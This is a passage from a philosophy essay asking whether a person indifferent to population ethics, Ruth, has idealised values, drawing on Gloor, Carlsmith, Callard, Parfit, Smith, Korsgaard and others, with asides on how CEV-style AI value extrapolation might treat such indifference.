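4. The reflector goes on caring to the end. Gloor observes that people who neglect their own needs for too long can burn out and abandon even a life goal. An aid worker refuses every day off for eight years, and then signs a draft that she would once have torn up.

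5. The reflector reports sincerely. A son expects his father to read the statement, so he writes that nothing matters more to him than the family firm.

6. The reflector can say "I am indifferent" in a way that nobody could confuse with giving up. Two sisters receive a form with a single box marked "no preference". One has compared the options for a year and found them equally good, while the other stopped reading on the second day, and both tick the box.

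The sisters' problem is a fault in the form, and a designer could fix it with a second box. A designer could also explain the question to the widower and make clear to the civil servant who will act on his answer. Caring and honesty are harder to supply from outside.

A person can be willing to spend time in the house and still fail the test. The scholar of population ethics would gladly stay for centuries, but only to find out which theory is best. His statement could be excellent on that subject without showing what he values.

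A strict reading of the fourth condition would disqualify people for changing their minds. A commenter on *The Life-Goals Framework* imagines someone who falls in love, has years of honest and interesting conversations with their partner, and ends up with a different goal. Most people would not mind changing in this way. Gloor replied that the book *Human Compatible* phrases the issue well by asking which processes of preference change a person endorses. The same question applies to loss of interest. The aid worker would have objected in advance to a conclusion that came from exhaustion, so she fails. Someone may still pass if they lose interest because twenty years of good argument convinced them that the original question was confused.

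### How many people would qualify

These conditions could leave most people without idealised values. If 90 per cent of people met each of the six conditions, and the conditions were statistically independent, only 53 per cent (0.9^6) would meet them all. If 80 per cent met each condition, 26 per cent would meet them all. These figures are invented, and the real share would probably be higher than such calculations imply, because people who care about a question are more likely to understand it and to answer honestly. But the share could be much lower if few people care about the question.

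A defender can reply that the third condition does not require a life goal. Few people organise their lives around morality, but many more want to be fair to their children or to avoid doing something terrible by accident, and they might reflect for that reason. The conditions can also apply to one question at a time. Ruth might have no interest in population ethics and still worry about what she owes her brother. If she would reflect carefully about him, she could learn something from the procedure about what she owes him, but nothing about population ethics. Gloor similarly allows that people can have settled views in some parts of morality and none in others.

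Dividing up the questions helps less when they overlap. How much Ruth should give her brother depends partly on how much she thinks strangers matter, and she may still find the question about strangers dull. Her answer about her brother would then be an idealised value that relies on an opinion she has never examined.

This objection is more serious for some uses of the procedure than for others. If reflection is just one way for people to learn about their values, it does not matter much that many of them will never use it. But idealising subjectivism is a theory of what makes anything valuable for a person. If a theorist adds the restriction and offers no other source of value, the theory implies that nothing is valuable for Ruth, not even her days on the lake, which is very hard to believe. Anyone who accepts the restriction should therefore give up the claim that idealised reflection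 accounts for all value, and allow that something can be good for Ruth without it.

### Finding out who would care

Even a generous set of conditions is hard to apply in advance. Whether Ruth would become interested after a fortnight of talking to the adviser depends on how she would behave in the house, the *s(p, E)* of the earlier notation. Gloor thinks even keen reflectors cannot know in advance how their options will look to them inside the procedure. The obvious way to find out how Ruth would respond is to put her in the house and watch. But if designers have to run the procedure to learn whether it applies to someone, they cannot use the conditions to decide whom to run it on.

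A defender can accept this and check afterwards whether the conditions were met. An audiologist, for example, can leave long silences between tones to catch a patient who presses at random, and discard the chart after the test if the patient did so. Under CEV, the AI would only be predicting people's reflection, so no real person would waste a month reflecting if the predicted reflection failed to meet the conditions.

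Someone would have to choose which results to discard, and an official who disliked Ruth's conclusions could always discard them by saying that her attention had wandered. To prevent this, the designers would need to fix their criteria before seeing any results. As far as possible, they should also judge the record of a stay without reading the final statement, though they might need part of it to tell whether the person had understood the question.

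A more troubling problem is that there may be no stable fact about whether Ruth would use the procedure. Suppose an AI simulates her stay ten times, with small differences in the weather. In seven runs she goes rowing every day. In the other three, rain keeps her indoors on the second morning, she starts talking to the adviser to pass the time, and she ends up working with real interest for years. Gloor's idea of under-definedness then applies to her eligibility as well as her values, because the facts about her do not settle whether she would reflect.

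A defender could use only the three rainy runs, since only those meet the conditions, and in those runs Ruth's interest is as real as anyone's. But she goes rowing in most of the runs, so the defender would have to explain why the minority in which she studies should represent her. The restriction was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that question.

### People who come to care by taking part

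The rainy runs also suggest that initial interest is a poor test, because people often come to care about something by doing it. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard defines aspiration as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new. She focuses on cases in which the person only partly grasps the value they are trying to acquire.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains the idea with Callard's example of two students in a music class, whom he names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would happily get one without learning to appreciate music. Jane also wants a good grade, but she would refuse a shortcut that didn't help her appreciate music. She does not love music yet. She may have to force herself through a symphony or promise herself chocolate for listening a little longer, and she cannot say to her own satisfaction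 what she hopes to gain.

A strict test of present interest might exclude Jane as well as Brad. It would be perverse to exclude someone who wants to care about population ethics and bribes herself with chocolate to finish a chapter on it. The third condition should therefore also admit people who are trying to care. Jane's attitude to shortcuts suggests a way to recognise them. A designer could offer reflectors a polished statement of values that everyone would accept as finished, with no assurance that it was right. Someone like Brad would sign it, but someone like Jane would refuse because signing would end her chance to learn what she wanted to learn. The nurse would first want to know whether the statement was right.

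Callard thinks that people like Jane act on what she calls proleptic reasons. One side of such a reason appeals to Jane as she is now, and the other reflects the person she is trying to become. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) argues against internalists about reasons, who hold that people's reasons follow by rational extrapolation from their current desires. She thinks learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying values one already has, so no such extrapolation can produce a proleptic reason. If she is right, a designer who asked only what followed from Jane's present desires would miss a good reason for her to stay in the house.

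Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason. He once detested running but wanted to enjoy it. He liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, and those reasons were enough to keep him going. As running became easier, he noticed more to enjoy, such as control over his fatigue, and eventually he loved running itself. He had ordinary reasons at every stage, and only the balance between them changed. He also doesn't find Jane's vagueness about music unusual, since people rarely understand their goals completely. She can at least say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects value it.

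Which of them is right matters little for the restriction, because both describe people who become interested by carrying on. Katsafanas's account may even make it easier to see how someone reluctant to reflect could begin. For example, a person might keep talking about ethics at dinner only because they enjoy the company, until the subject starts to interest them.

Neither account describes Ruth as she is on arrival. In *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)*, a 2018 interview on the economist Tyler Cowen's Conversations with Tyler, Callard says that people cannot aspire to something without knowing that they do. Ruth has no wish to become someone who cares about ethics, whereas even Katsafanas wanted to enjoy running before he enjoyed it. According to *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of the book, Callard's aspirants have no actual desire to engage in their pursuits,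 only intellectual respect for them. The reviewer means this as a criticism, but Ruth lacks even intellectual respect for moral inquiry and merely has nothing against it.

People can also become interested in something without setting out to. In the same interview, Callard describes how this happened to her, though she does not present it as a case of aspiration. At school she was drawn to mathematics and physics because there seemed to be truths there. At university she took a class that read the *Odyssey*, Genesis and Plato, and the teacher got her to see that questions such as whether to be a vegetarian could be about truths too, which had not really occurred to her before. A test of moral interest on the first day of term might have excluded her, even though she later became a philosopher.

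A defender should therefore look for interest throughout the stay, not only on arrival. This makes the view more generous, but it also means that everyone gets a chance to use the house and the conditions only determine whose statements count. Ruth's half page still does not count, because she never began.

Designers who borrowed Callard's account would also have to make a judgement about value in advance. She holds that we count people as aspiring only if we think what they are moving towards is good. She tried to describe an aspiring gangster and found that every description fitted an ambitious gangster equally well, one who was pursuing desires he already had. To count Jane's moral counterpart as an aspirant, the designers would have to assume that it is good to care about ethics. Most people would grant this, but the assumption does not come from anybody's idealised reflection.

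Callard also accepts that aspirants learn by imitating others and make many mistakes. Someone who has just become interested in the question may begin by repeating whatever the most impressive guest in the house believes, so designers should be slow to treat her first statement as final.

### What to do about everyone else

A defender has to say how an AI or a government should treat people outside the procedure, since its decisions may still affect them. The simplest policy is to follow their present wishes. The AI or government would then respect Ruth's love of the lake, and could still correct her mistakes about how to get what she wants, as with Fred's diamond. Her half page would still guide action, but only as a record of what she wants now, and she could replace it next year.

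This policy is harder to apply to people whose wishes mostly concern the next few days. Gloor thinks it is unclear how to extract systematic long-term preferences from someone without life goals. In reply to a commenter, he imagines a person who has no responsibilities and plays video games as much as they can. He thinks we should still care for this person and that they obviously should not suffer, but beyond that, he sees "degrees of freedom" in how to treat them.

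Ruth has no present wish about some questions, such as whether there should be more people. A defender of this view could leave those questions open, so that she or someone else can return to them later. That works only for questions that can wait. If the people around the lake must decide by spring whether to dam the river, leaving the question open means the river won't be dammed, whatever Ruth would eventually have thought.

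In such cases other people may have to decide. Ruth might welcome this. If she says "ask my sister, she thinks about these things", she has delegated the question and given her sister's answer authority. She has given no such authority to people who decide for her simply because they did the reflecting while she was out in the boat. Those people may also have unusual values, because selecting people for their willingness to reflect would favour a certain sort of person.

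In an election, officials count the votes of people who turn up and do not record an absent citizen as supporting either side. The winners still owe that citizen clean water and police protection. Similarly, people who meet the conditions could decide about the dam, as long as they gave Ruth's interests full weight. They would have much less right to decide how she spends her summers. Gloor argues that, for an anti-realist, having a moral goal does not by itself justify overriding other people's life goals. A defender of the restriction would need to extend this protection to people who have no life goals, because the restriction is most likely to exclude them.

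Ruth might still object to being treated as an absent voter. She could say that she did give an answer, that she really does not mind whether there are more people, and that nobody has given her a good reason to leave this out.

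## The view that indifference is itself the answer

The second view starts by accepting Ruth's complaint. On this view, she has answered the question by saying that she does not mind whether there are more people, and nothing went wrong during her stay.

### How the view follows from idealising subjectivism

Carlsmith formulates idealising subjectivism as a claim about intrinsic value relative to a person. Something has this value if and only if the person would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealisation procedure, and it has the value because they would have those attitudes. Different versions of the theory use different attitudes, such as desires, cares, judgements or commitments. Calling something valuable relative to Ruth means, roughly, that it gives her a reason to act.

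The word "because" separates the theory from moral realism. A realist can agree that a perfectly informed Ruth would value the right things, since knowing what is valuable might be part of being perfectly informed. If that Ruth did not care about something important, the realist would conclude that she was not perfectly informed. An idealising subjectivist cannot say this, because on their theory her idealised attitudes create value, so there is no prior value for her to overlook.

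The argument about Ruth is then short:

1. The number of people matters, relative to Ruth, only if an idealised Ruth would care about it.
2. An idealised Ruth would not care about it.
3. So the number of people does not matter relative to Ruth, and she makes no mistake in not caring.

Carlsmith gives a reason, which he associates with David Hume, to doubt that enough information would make Ruth care. On this view, people can learn from facts how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. If that is true of the few facts Ruth knows now, it is also true of all the facts together.

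Carlsmith thinks people can be wrong about what is valuable relative to them. In his examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would drop it if she realised that she only wanted to impress a friend. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows that donating the money would probably save several lives. He would donate it if he imagined those lives vividly.

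Ruth has no illusions like Alfred's, since she has hardly any beliefs about population ethics, but she might resemble Betty or Denny. Her case would be like Betty's if her boredom turned out to be resentment of her sister, who enjoys these questions. A resemblance to Denny is harder to rule out, because Ruth may never have pictured what it would mean for a billion more people to live, and we can't tell from her month of rowing how she would respond if she did. The second premise is therefore a prediction that someone would have to check.

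### Who gives a hypothetical self its authority

Carlsmith doubts that any procedure picks out a single authoritative set of values. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self, because what someone would become under certain conditions is one more fact about them, and they have to decide what to do about it.

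The decision can be a matter of degree. Carlsmith sometimes consults an imaginary "ghost" of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He trusts his ghosts less as he imagines them copying and modifying themselves until he can no longer follow them.

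Suppose Ruth grants such selves no authority at all. The adviser tells her that a Ruth who had studied for forty years would have wanted a much larger population, and she replies, "Good for her." On Carlsmith's account, the adviser has no further argument of that kind. It can still point out mistakes in how she pursues her aims, for instance that the bread she feeds the ducks makes them ill. Carlsmith thinks the version of the theory he prefers mostly comes down to the ordinary observations that people can make mistakes about how to get what they value and can choose to defer to various procedures and imaginary selves. Ruth can therefore accept the adviser's help with the ducks without deferring to the Ruth who studied for forty years.

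If reflection has authority only for people who grant it, a designer cannot justify overruling Ruth by appealing to what a better version of her would want. But this also weakens the half page she wrote, because her stay in the house gives it no extra authority. Her indifference counts because she has it now, and would stop counting if she lost it. Treating the half page as her permanent values would give the procedure an authority that she refused to give it.

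It also matters whether Ruth has refused or has never considered the question. Carlsmith thinks people partly create their values by choosing, and that such choices differ from arbitrary picks because they do not leave the chooser indifferent. If Ruth had looked carefully at her studious counterpart and turned her down, she would have made such a choice. But she has not chosen anything, and Carlsmith gives a reason not to treat her reluctance as final. If a person's present attitudes to reflection settled which procedure counted, those attitudes could never be mistaken. Yet some people would endorse procedures that locked in their beliefs early and kept them permanently ignorant, and most of us would think they were mistaken.

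### Indifference and gaps in a ranking

Ruth's "I don't mind" is an answer only if it expresses indifference, meaning that she ranks the two worlds as equally good and her values permit either. If she has no attitude, she has not ranked them, and her values are under-defined on that point.

The earlier offer of a slightly better version of one world is a way to tell these apart. Let A be a world of ten billion people, B a world of one billion, and A+ the same as A but with a new footpath round the lake, which Ruth would enjoy. If A and B are equally good in her view, and A+ is better than A, then A+ must also be better than B. So if Ruth has no preference between A and B and still has none between A+ and B, she did not rank A and B as equal, and her ranking has a gap.

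Some invented numbers show how wide a gap can be. Suppose Ruth cannot decide between several ways of comparing the two worlds, and forms a preference only when they all agree. The comparison most favourable to A makes it better than B by the value of ten footpaths, and the least favourable makes it worse by the same amount. Adding one footpath to A moves the range from (−10, +10) to (−9, +11), so she still has no preference. Every comparison would favour A only if more than ten footpaths were added, whereas one would have been enough if she had been exactly indifferent.

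An AI that mistook a gap for indifference could make Ruth worse off by her own standards without her ever objecting. Suppose it plans to bring about A+. B becomes slightly easier to arrange, and because Ruth has no preference between A+ and B, the AI switches. Then A becomes easier than B, and the AI switches again. Ruth now has ten billion people and no footpath, although she would rather have had the footpath as well. If she had been indifferent between A and B, she would have preferred A+ to B and objected to the first switch. The AI could avoid the loss by remembering the options it had given up and rejecting any option she ranked below one of them.

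The test can also give the wrong result for someone who ignores the question. Ruth likes footpaths and gives no thought to the other nine billion people, so when offered A+ or B she picks the footpath. A person who had weighed the two populations for years and found them equal would do the same. To tell the two apart, we can leave out the footpath and instead make each of the ten billion people slightly happier. Ruth agrees that this is better than A but has no idea how it compares with B. If she had ranked A and B as equal, she would have to prefer the happier ten billion to B. The most likely explanation is that she chose the footpath by leaving the people out of the comparison.

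### Pain on a future Tuesday

If nothing is wrong with not caring about population size, perhaps nothing is wrong with not caring about one's own agony. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences, except for pleasure or pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be worse, that he will feel it himself, and that the calendar is only a convention. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

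If the man would keep this pattern after ideal reflection, idealising subjectivism implies that his agony next Tuesday gives him no reason to choose Wednesday. Carlsmith admits that his theory has at least some implications of this sort. He also mentions ideally coherent people who eat bricks or try to maximise suffering, and treats such cases as following immediately from the view.

Sharon Street defended the man's coherence in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, describes her two versions of him. In one, his indifference ends when Tuesday begins, and he wakes horrified by what he booked on Monday, almost as if a new person took over his body once a week. Parfit's man is of this kind, since he cares about pain in the normal way on the Tuesday itself. In the other, the indifference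 continues through Tuesday, and he might experience the pain as a Buddhist monk experiences hot coals, too detached to suffer in the ordinary way. This man seems less obviously irrational once we imagine him in such detail.

The blog post objects that the monk-like man may not care about Tuesdays as such. Pain bothers him less on those days, so perhaps he is just avoiding suffering like everyone else. To find out, we could offer him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session would cause intense suffering and make him believe it was Wednesday, so his usual detachment would not help. The Wednesday session would cause moderate suffering. Choosing Wednesday would show that he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would make him seem as irrational as Parfit thought.

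The objection shows that we sympathise with Street's monk partly because he suffers less, but not that a man who chose Tuesday would be contradicting himself. That man has all the facts, and the choice conflicts with none of his other desires. To call him mistaken, we need a standard besides information and coherence, and idealising subjectivists have given up any such standard. Anyone who finds his choice plainly wrong therefore has a reason to reject their theory, and if the theory fails, so does Ruth's defence.

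In his later book *On What Matters*, Parfit turned the point into a general argument that subjective theories are false because they cannot explain why everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, accepts that everyone has this reason but thinks subjectivists can explain it. He argues that people's attitudes give them reasons when they are accurately informed about the objects of those attitudes. Nobody could be better informed about a pain than the person who is feeling and hating it. A critic will ask why hatred that begins on Tuesday should give the man a reason on Monday, when he does not care. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*, defends a form of subjectivism on which a person's future reasons sometimes have authority over them now.

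Ruth's indifference is easier to defend than the Tuesday man's. As Sobel notes, more people accept that we all have reason to avoid future agony than that we all have reason to be moral, and many subjectivists allow that some people may have no reason to be moral. Even Parfit says that having no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. The people he calls irrational draw arbitrary lines within something they do care about. One, for example, gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out. Ruth would be open to the same criticism if she cared about future people on her side of the lake but not on the other. If she is equally unmoved by all of them, Parfit's examples do not show that she is irrational.

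### Apathy from illness or exhaustion

Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that what people want can differ from what they judge good. A person who is tired, sick or in despair may seem not to care about something because they have lost the desire to pursue it, while remaining convinced of its value. If so, we cannot infer what people value directly from what they feel moved to do.

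The loss may not even be a loss of desire. *Depression and the Good* (2023), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes the writer lying paralysed in bed during a depression while desperately wanting to get up. Getting up felt as impossible as if the writer had been handcuffed to the bedposts. An AI that watched such a person spend a month in the house would see them ask no questions and do no experiments, and might wrongly conclude that they did not care.

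A subjectivist can reply that a depressed or exhausted person is not in ideal conditions. But Carlsmith, in criticising idealisation, asks why a cool hour should count as more ideal than a hot one, and thinks that the facts alone cannot settle this. The subjectivist has a good answer in the case of the writer in bed, because the writer wanted to recover. Removing the depression would fulfil a wish the writer already had, much as CEV diminishes Fred's hatred of Steve because Fred hopes to be free of it.

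A person whose depression has removed all their desires has no such wish. Tully uses this kind of case in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* to argue against theories on which a person's life goes well when their desires are satisfied. Someone in that state seems to be doing terribly, yet has no frustrated desires to count against their well-being. An idealising subjectivist could consult the person as they were before the illness, or as they would be after it. But if hypothetical selves speak only for people who choose to let them, this person has made no such choice and may be unable to make it. Most of us would treat the depression anyway. A subjectivist who agrees has to choose which self counts on some basis other than the person's current attitudes.

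Ruth shows little sign of this kind of apathy, since she takes the boat out every day for pleasure. *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation* gives a further reason for doubt. It argues from clinical evidence that depressed people are less motivated than normal only by their judgements about their own happiness and well-being, and that their moral judgements move them as much as before. If that is right, an adviser should be more worried by a reflector who writes listlessly about her own future than by one who enjoys her days and finds ethics dull. Exhaustion is easier to check, because the adviser can let the person sleep, wait a month and ask again.

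### Costs that fall on other people

Ruth's indifference may do no harm while it concerns only her own plans, but the people around the lake have to decide about the dam. Suppose that of a hundred residents, ninety do not mind, eight want the dam, and two would lose their homes. An official who counted "I don't mind" as consent would report ninety-eight in favour and two against, while one who left out the indifferent would report eight in favour and two against. The dam goes ahead either way, so recording indifference correctly is not enough to protect the two households.

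A subjectivist can reply that the official has misused the theory. The theory defines what is valuable relative to Ruth, and the loss of a home is bad relative to the people who live in it. Her attitudes don't make the loss unimportant to them or give her the right to impose it.

That is a fair answer from a theory of value, but it leaves designers with a problem. In Christiano's proposal, one modelled person supplies the goals of an AI whose actions affect everyone. If that person were Ruth, questions she found dull would stay out of the AI's goals, however much they mattered to other people. CEV guards against this better because Yudkowsky required strong agreement, and no strong disagreement, among many people's extrapolated wishes. Strong opposition from the two households might therefore block the dam. The effect of the ninety is less clear, since they neither oppose the eight who want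 the dam nor agree with them.

Ruth may be one of the people who lose out. If she comes to care about population ethics at seventy, she will be like Parfit's man, who wakes on Tuesday to find that an earlier self has booked the operation. Her defender can avoid this by treating the half page as an answer for now, as her refusal to defer to hypothetical selves already suggested. But some decisions, such as how many people there will be, may be irreversible by the time she changes her mind.

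### Whether the procedure produced the indifference

The argument for the view depends on what an idealised Ruth would care about. Almost every version of idealising subjectivism requires the idealised person to have full information, or at least much more than they have now. Ruth doesn't meet this requirement, because she spent the month before writing her half page rowing and ended it with about as much information as she had at the start. She was already indifferent when she arrived, so her indifference cannot show that the second premise is true.

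A defender might say that the procedure lets reflectors decide how much to learn, and that Ruth made that decision. But if an idealised person is only someone who has had the opportunity to learn, then Ruth's opinions are correct by definition, and so are those of the reflector who stops on the first morning. Alfred's puppy has no happiness, but if he spent a month in the house without asking about the puppy, its happiness would still be valuable relative to him.

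Sobel's condition suggests a better way to read the half page, which is to weigh each line by how accurately informed Ruth is about its subject. She knows exactly what it is like to be out on the water on a still morning, so her statement that she values this deserves full weight. She has little idea what she is being indifferent to when she writes that she does not mind whether there are billions more people, so that line should count for much less.

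The view fits a different Ruth better. Suppose she rows in the mornings and spends her afternoons with the adviser. Over several years she learns the arguments about population and the objections to them, and has copies of herself live in crowded worlds and empty ones. She is healthy, she enjoys the company, and no footpath or change in anyone's happiness makes her answers inconsistent. At the end she says she understands the question and still does not mind. An idealising subjectivist has no grounds for asking her to think again. An opponent would have to show either that nobody could understand all this and remain unmoved, or that a person who did was not fully rational.

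## The view that a fully idealised person would care

Supporters of the third view accept that challenge. They think that if Ruth studied population ethics for years and still did not mind how many people there are, she would lack something that a fully idealised person has. Some include concern for others in the ideal, alongside information and clear thinking. Others think this is unnecessary, because a person who was fully rational, or who understood what acting involves, would already care.

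### An observer without favourites

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, can imagine all of those facts vividly at once, and reacts consistently. The observer is also disinterested, with no interests tied to particular people or things, and dispassionate, with no jealousy, self-love or personal hatred. Otherwise the observer is a normal person.

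It is unclear what would move this observer to react. Most people care about hunger because they have been hungry themselves or love someone who might be. Firth removed only attachments to particular individuals, so the observer could still have a general wish that nobody should starve, but his list does not include that wish. If the observer has it, it comes from being normal in other respects, and plenty of normal people find population ethics dull. An observer could therefore be disinterested, as a good judge should be, and still not care about the question.

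In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe objects that Firth made the observer so remote from human feeling that we cannot easily find out how it would react, or say why its reactions should bind or motivate us. Ben-Moshe prefers the impartial spectator of Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). On Smith's account, we imagine ourselves in another person's place and approve of their feelings if they match what we feel there. We notice that other people judge us in the same way, and we learn to see ourselves through their eyes. But some of those people are misinformed or have something to gain. Because we want to deserve praise and not just receive it, we start to imagine a well-informed bystander with no stake in the matter.

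Smith's spectator reacts by imagining being in other people's situations. If the people around the lake consult the spectator about the dam, the spectator imagines both losing a home to the water and going without what the dam would supply. Population ethics is harder, because people who may never exist have no situation for the spectator to imagine.

The account also relies on a wish to deserve praise, which Smith thought human beings have by nature. Ruth probably has this wish about how she treats her brother. If she has no such wish about population ethics, the spectator could condemn her indifference without giving her any motive to change. Ben-Moshe counts motivation among the challenges that an ideal observer theory must meet. Nick Zangwill makes the related objection that theories of this kind cannot accommodate people who act from duty, and *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers,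 and the Motive of Duty* (2004) replies to him.

### An advisor who looks after one person

Other theorists use the idealised figure for a narrower purpose. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a collection that includes his 1986 essay on moral realism, Railton (2003) tries to explain what is good for a particular person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is the same man with complete knowledge of his body and circumstances, a perfect imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, rather than what he wants for himself. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear fluids.

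Putting the question this way gives Lonnie-Plus a stake in the answer, since he has to imagine that the upset stomach will be his own. Railton does not add any affection for Lonnie, so the device works only if Lonnie-Plus still cares what would happen to him in Lonnie's position. Someone who had come to think of bodily comfort as trivial could know exactly how the illness feels and have no wish about it either way. Railton could reply that Lonnie's interest in clear fluids consists in the facts about his body and situation, not in anyone's wishes. But Lonnie-Plus's wishes pick out those facts from all the others about Lonnie, so an advisor without wishes would pick out none.

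Critics of ideal advisors in the 1990s mostly raised a different objection. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls that he in 1994, Connie Rosati in 1995 and several others doubted that anyone could have a "perfect forecast" of every life open to them. In his example, an advisor who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone would.

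The same difficulty affects an advisor's interest in a question. Suppose Ruth-Plus has heard every argument about population thousands of times. We might learn very little from her boredom, or from any enthusiasm she had built up over centuries, about how those arguments would strike Ruth on a first hearing.

Even a devoted advisor might not help with Ruth's half page. Railton's ideal advisor wants what is good for the person advised, but does not have to care about anyone else. Ruth-Plus might conclude that Ruth will have a happier life if she never reads a book on ethics.

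Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" adds moral concern only for people who already wish to have it, as Fred wished to be free of hatred. If Ruth's sister wishes that Ruth took ethics more seriously, that does not count as Ruth's own wish. CEV also extrapolates people in one another's company, so the AI might predict that the sister would persuade Ruth to care. Ruth would then care because of her sister's influence, not because the definition of the ideal required it.

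### Whether a rational person must care

Michael Smith, a contemporary philosopher, tried in *The Moral Problem* (1994) to get concern out of rationality. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of them would want them to do it.
2. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and has made their desires as coherent and unified as possible.
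3. Reasons are the same for everyone in the same circumstances, so all fully rational people would agree on what to want in those circumstances.
4. Moral requirements are reasons of this kind, so any fully rational person would want to comply with them.

If fully rational people would all end up caring how many people there are, Ruth's years of study would not have made her fully rational, even if she thought they had. The argument therefore depends on whether fully rational people would agree. Smith treated this as an open question but was encouraged by how much agreement moral argument had already produced.

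Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives several reasons to discount that agreement. Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree about them without sharing deeper values. People also face pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Nobody has reflected very much yet, either. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart.

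Requiring a person's desires to be coherent also constrains them less than it seems to. Hayward (2017) points out in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection* that reflection uses some of a person's judgements to test others, and that someone can hold almost any two ethical principles without contradicting themselves. His target is a kind of moral realism, but the point also applies to Ruth. Her wishes for quiet mornings, a sound boat and her brother's good opinion fit together well. A new concern for billions of possible people would not obviously make her desires more coherent, and might make them conflict.

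Railton is a moral realist, but he thinks that a rational person can lack any reason to be moral. He borrows a character from Hume, the sensible knave, who cheats whenever it pays. Railton's knave admits that his attitude is unjust and adds, "But what is that to me?" He understands the word "unjust" and can tell honest officials from those who only seem honest, which his schemes require. He also knows that justice makes most people's lives better, but he has other aims. For Railton, being rational means pursuing one's aims well, and the knave may do that perfectly.

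Michael Smith could answer that the knave is irrational in a way that Railton's conception of rationality leaves out. He would then have to explain, without mentioning justice or other people's welfare, what the knave gets wrong. Agreement among fully rational people would give him an explanation, but whether they would agree is the point in dispute. If he simply counts concern as part of being rational, he makes it part of the ideal by definition.

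### Whether anyone who acts must care

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from what a person needs in order to act. Unlike an animal, a person can notice an impulse and ask whether to follow it, and she needs a reason to settle the question. Korsgaard thinks our reasons come from descriptions under which we value ourselves, which she calls practical identities. Ruth may value herself as a sister or as someone who loves the water. She could give up either description, but if she gave up all of them, she would have no reason to do anything.

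Ruth needs some identity or other because she is a creature that reflects on its impulses, not because she is a rower. Korsgaard, following Kant, calls this reflective nature her humanity, and concludes that Ruth must value it if she is to value anything else. She then argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so Ruth cannot treat her own humanity as a source of reasons and ignore everyone else's. If all this is right, Ruth commits herself to caring about other people even when she chooses to row.

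Critics have attacked nearly every step. They object that Ruth may need an identity without having to value whatever makes her need one, and an egoist will say that her reasons are hers alone. The conclusion would require Ruth to take seriously the two households that might lose their homes to the dam. But it is much less clear that it would require her to have a view about whether more people should come into existence, since people who never exist have no humanity for her to ignore.

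David Enoch's reply, in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), applies even if every step succeeds. If nobody counts as an agent without certain aims, someone can still ask why they should be an agent and not a "shmagent", his word for a being very like an agent but without those aims. Trying to checkmate the other player may be part of playing chess, but a man who moves the pieces for some other purpose need not mind hearing that he is not really playing. He would need a reason to play chess before its aims gave him a reason to do anything. Ruth could similarly say that if acting commits her to humanity, then what she does on the lake is slightly different from acting, and she is happy to keep doing it.

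Korsgaard's defenders answer that no one can leave agency as they could leave a game of chess, because even asking for a reason to be an agent is something only agents do. This does make Ruth's reply sound odd. But someone who could never leave a chess tournament would not have to care about winning just because they were stuck there, and Enoch thinks the same is true of being unable to stop acting. His objection allows that people who already care about being agents, or about being consistent in what they value, may find Korsgaard's argument convincing, but it would then move them because of that existing concern.

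### Why someone who denies moral facts might still take part

Carlsmith (2023), in *Seeing more whole*, makes a more modest case. To explain why a person who does not believe in moral facts should bother with ethics, he appeals to a wish to know what one is doing and to take responsibility for it.

One of his examples, about Ruth's own question, starts with a small utopia. A second world has the same people, each slightly happier, plus a large number of lizards whose lives are barely worth living. This seems better, since nobody has lost anything. A third world has only lizards, all equal, with higher total and average happiness than the second. That seems better again. Yet most people would choose the original utopia over any number of barely happy lizards. Anyone who makes all three judgements has circular preferences.

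Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen:

| World | Who lives there | Total happiness | Average happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mixed world | 10 people at 101 and 1,000 lizards at 1 | 2,010 | 1.99 |
| Lizard world | 1,010 lizards at 2 | 2,020 | 2 |

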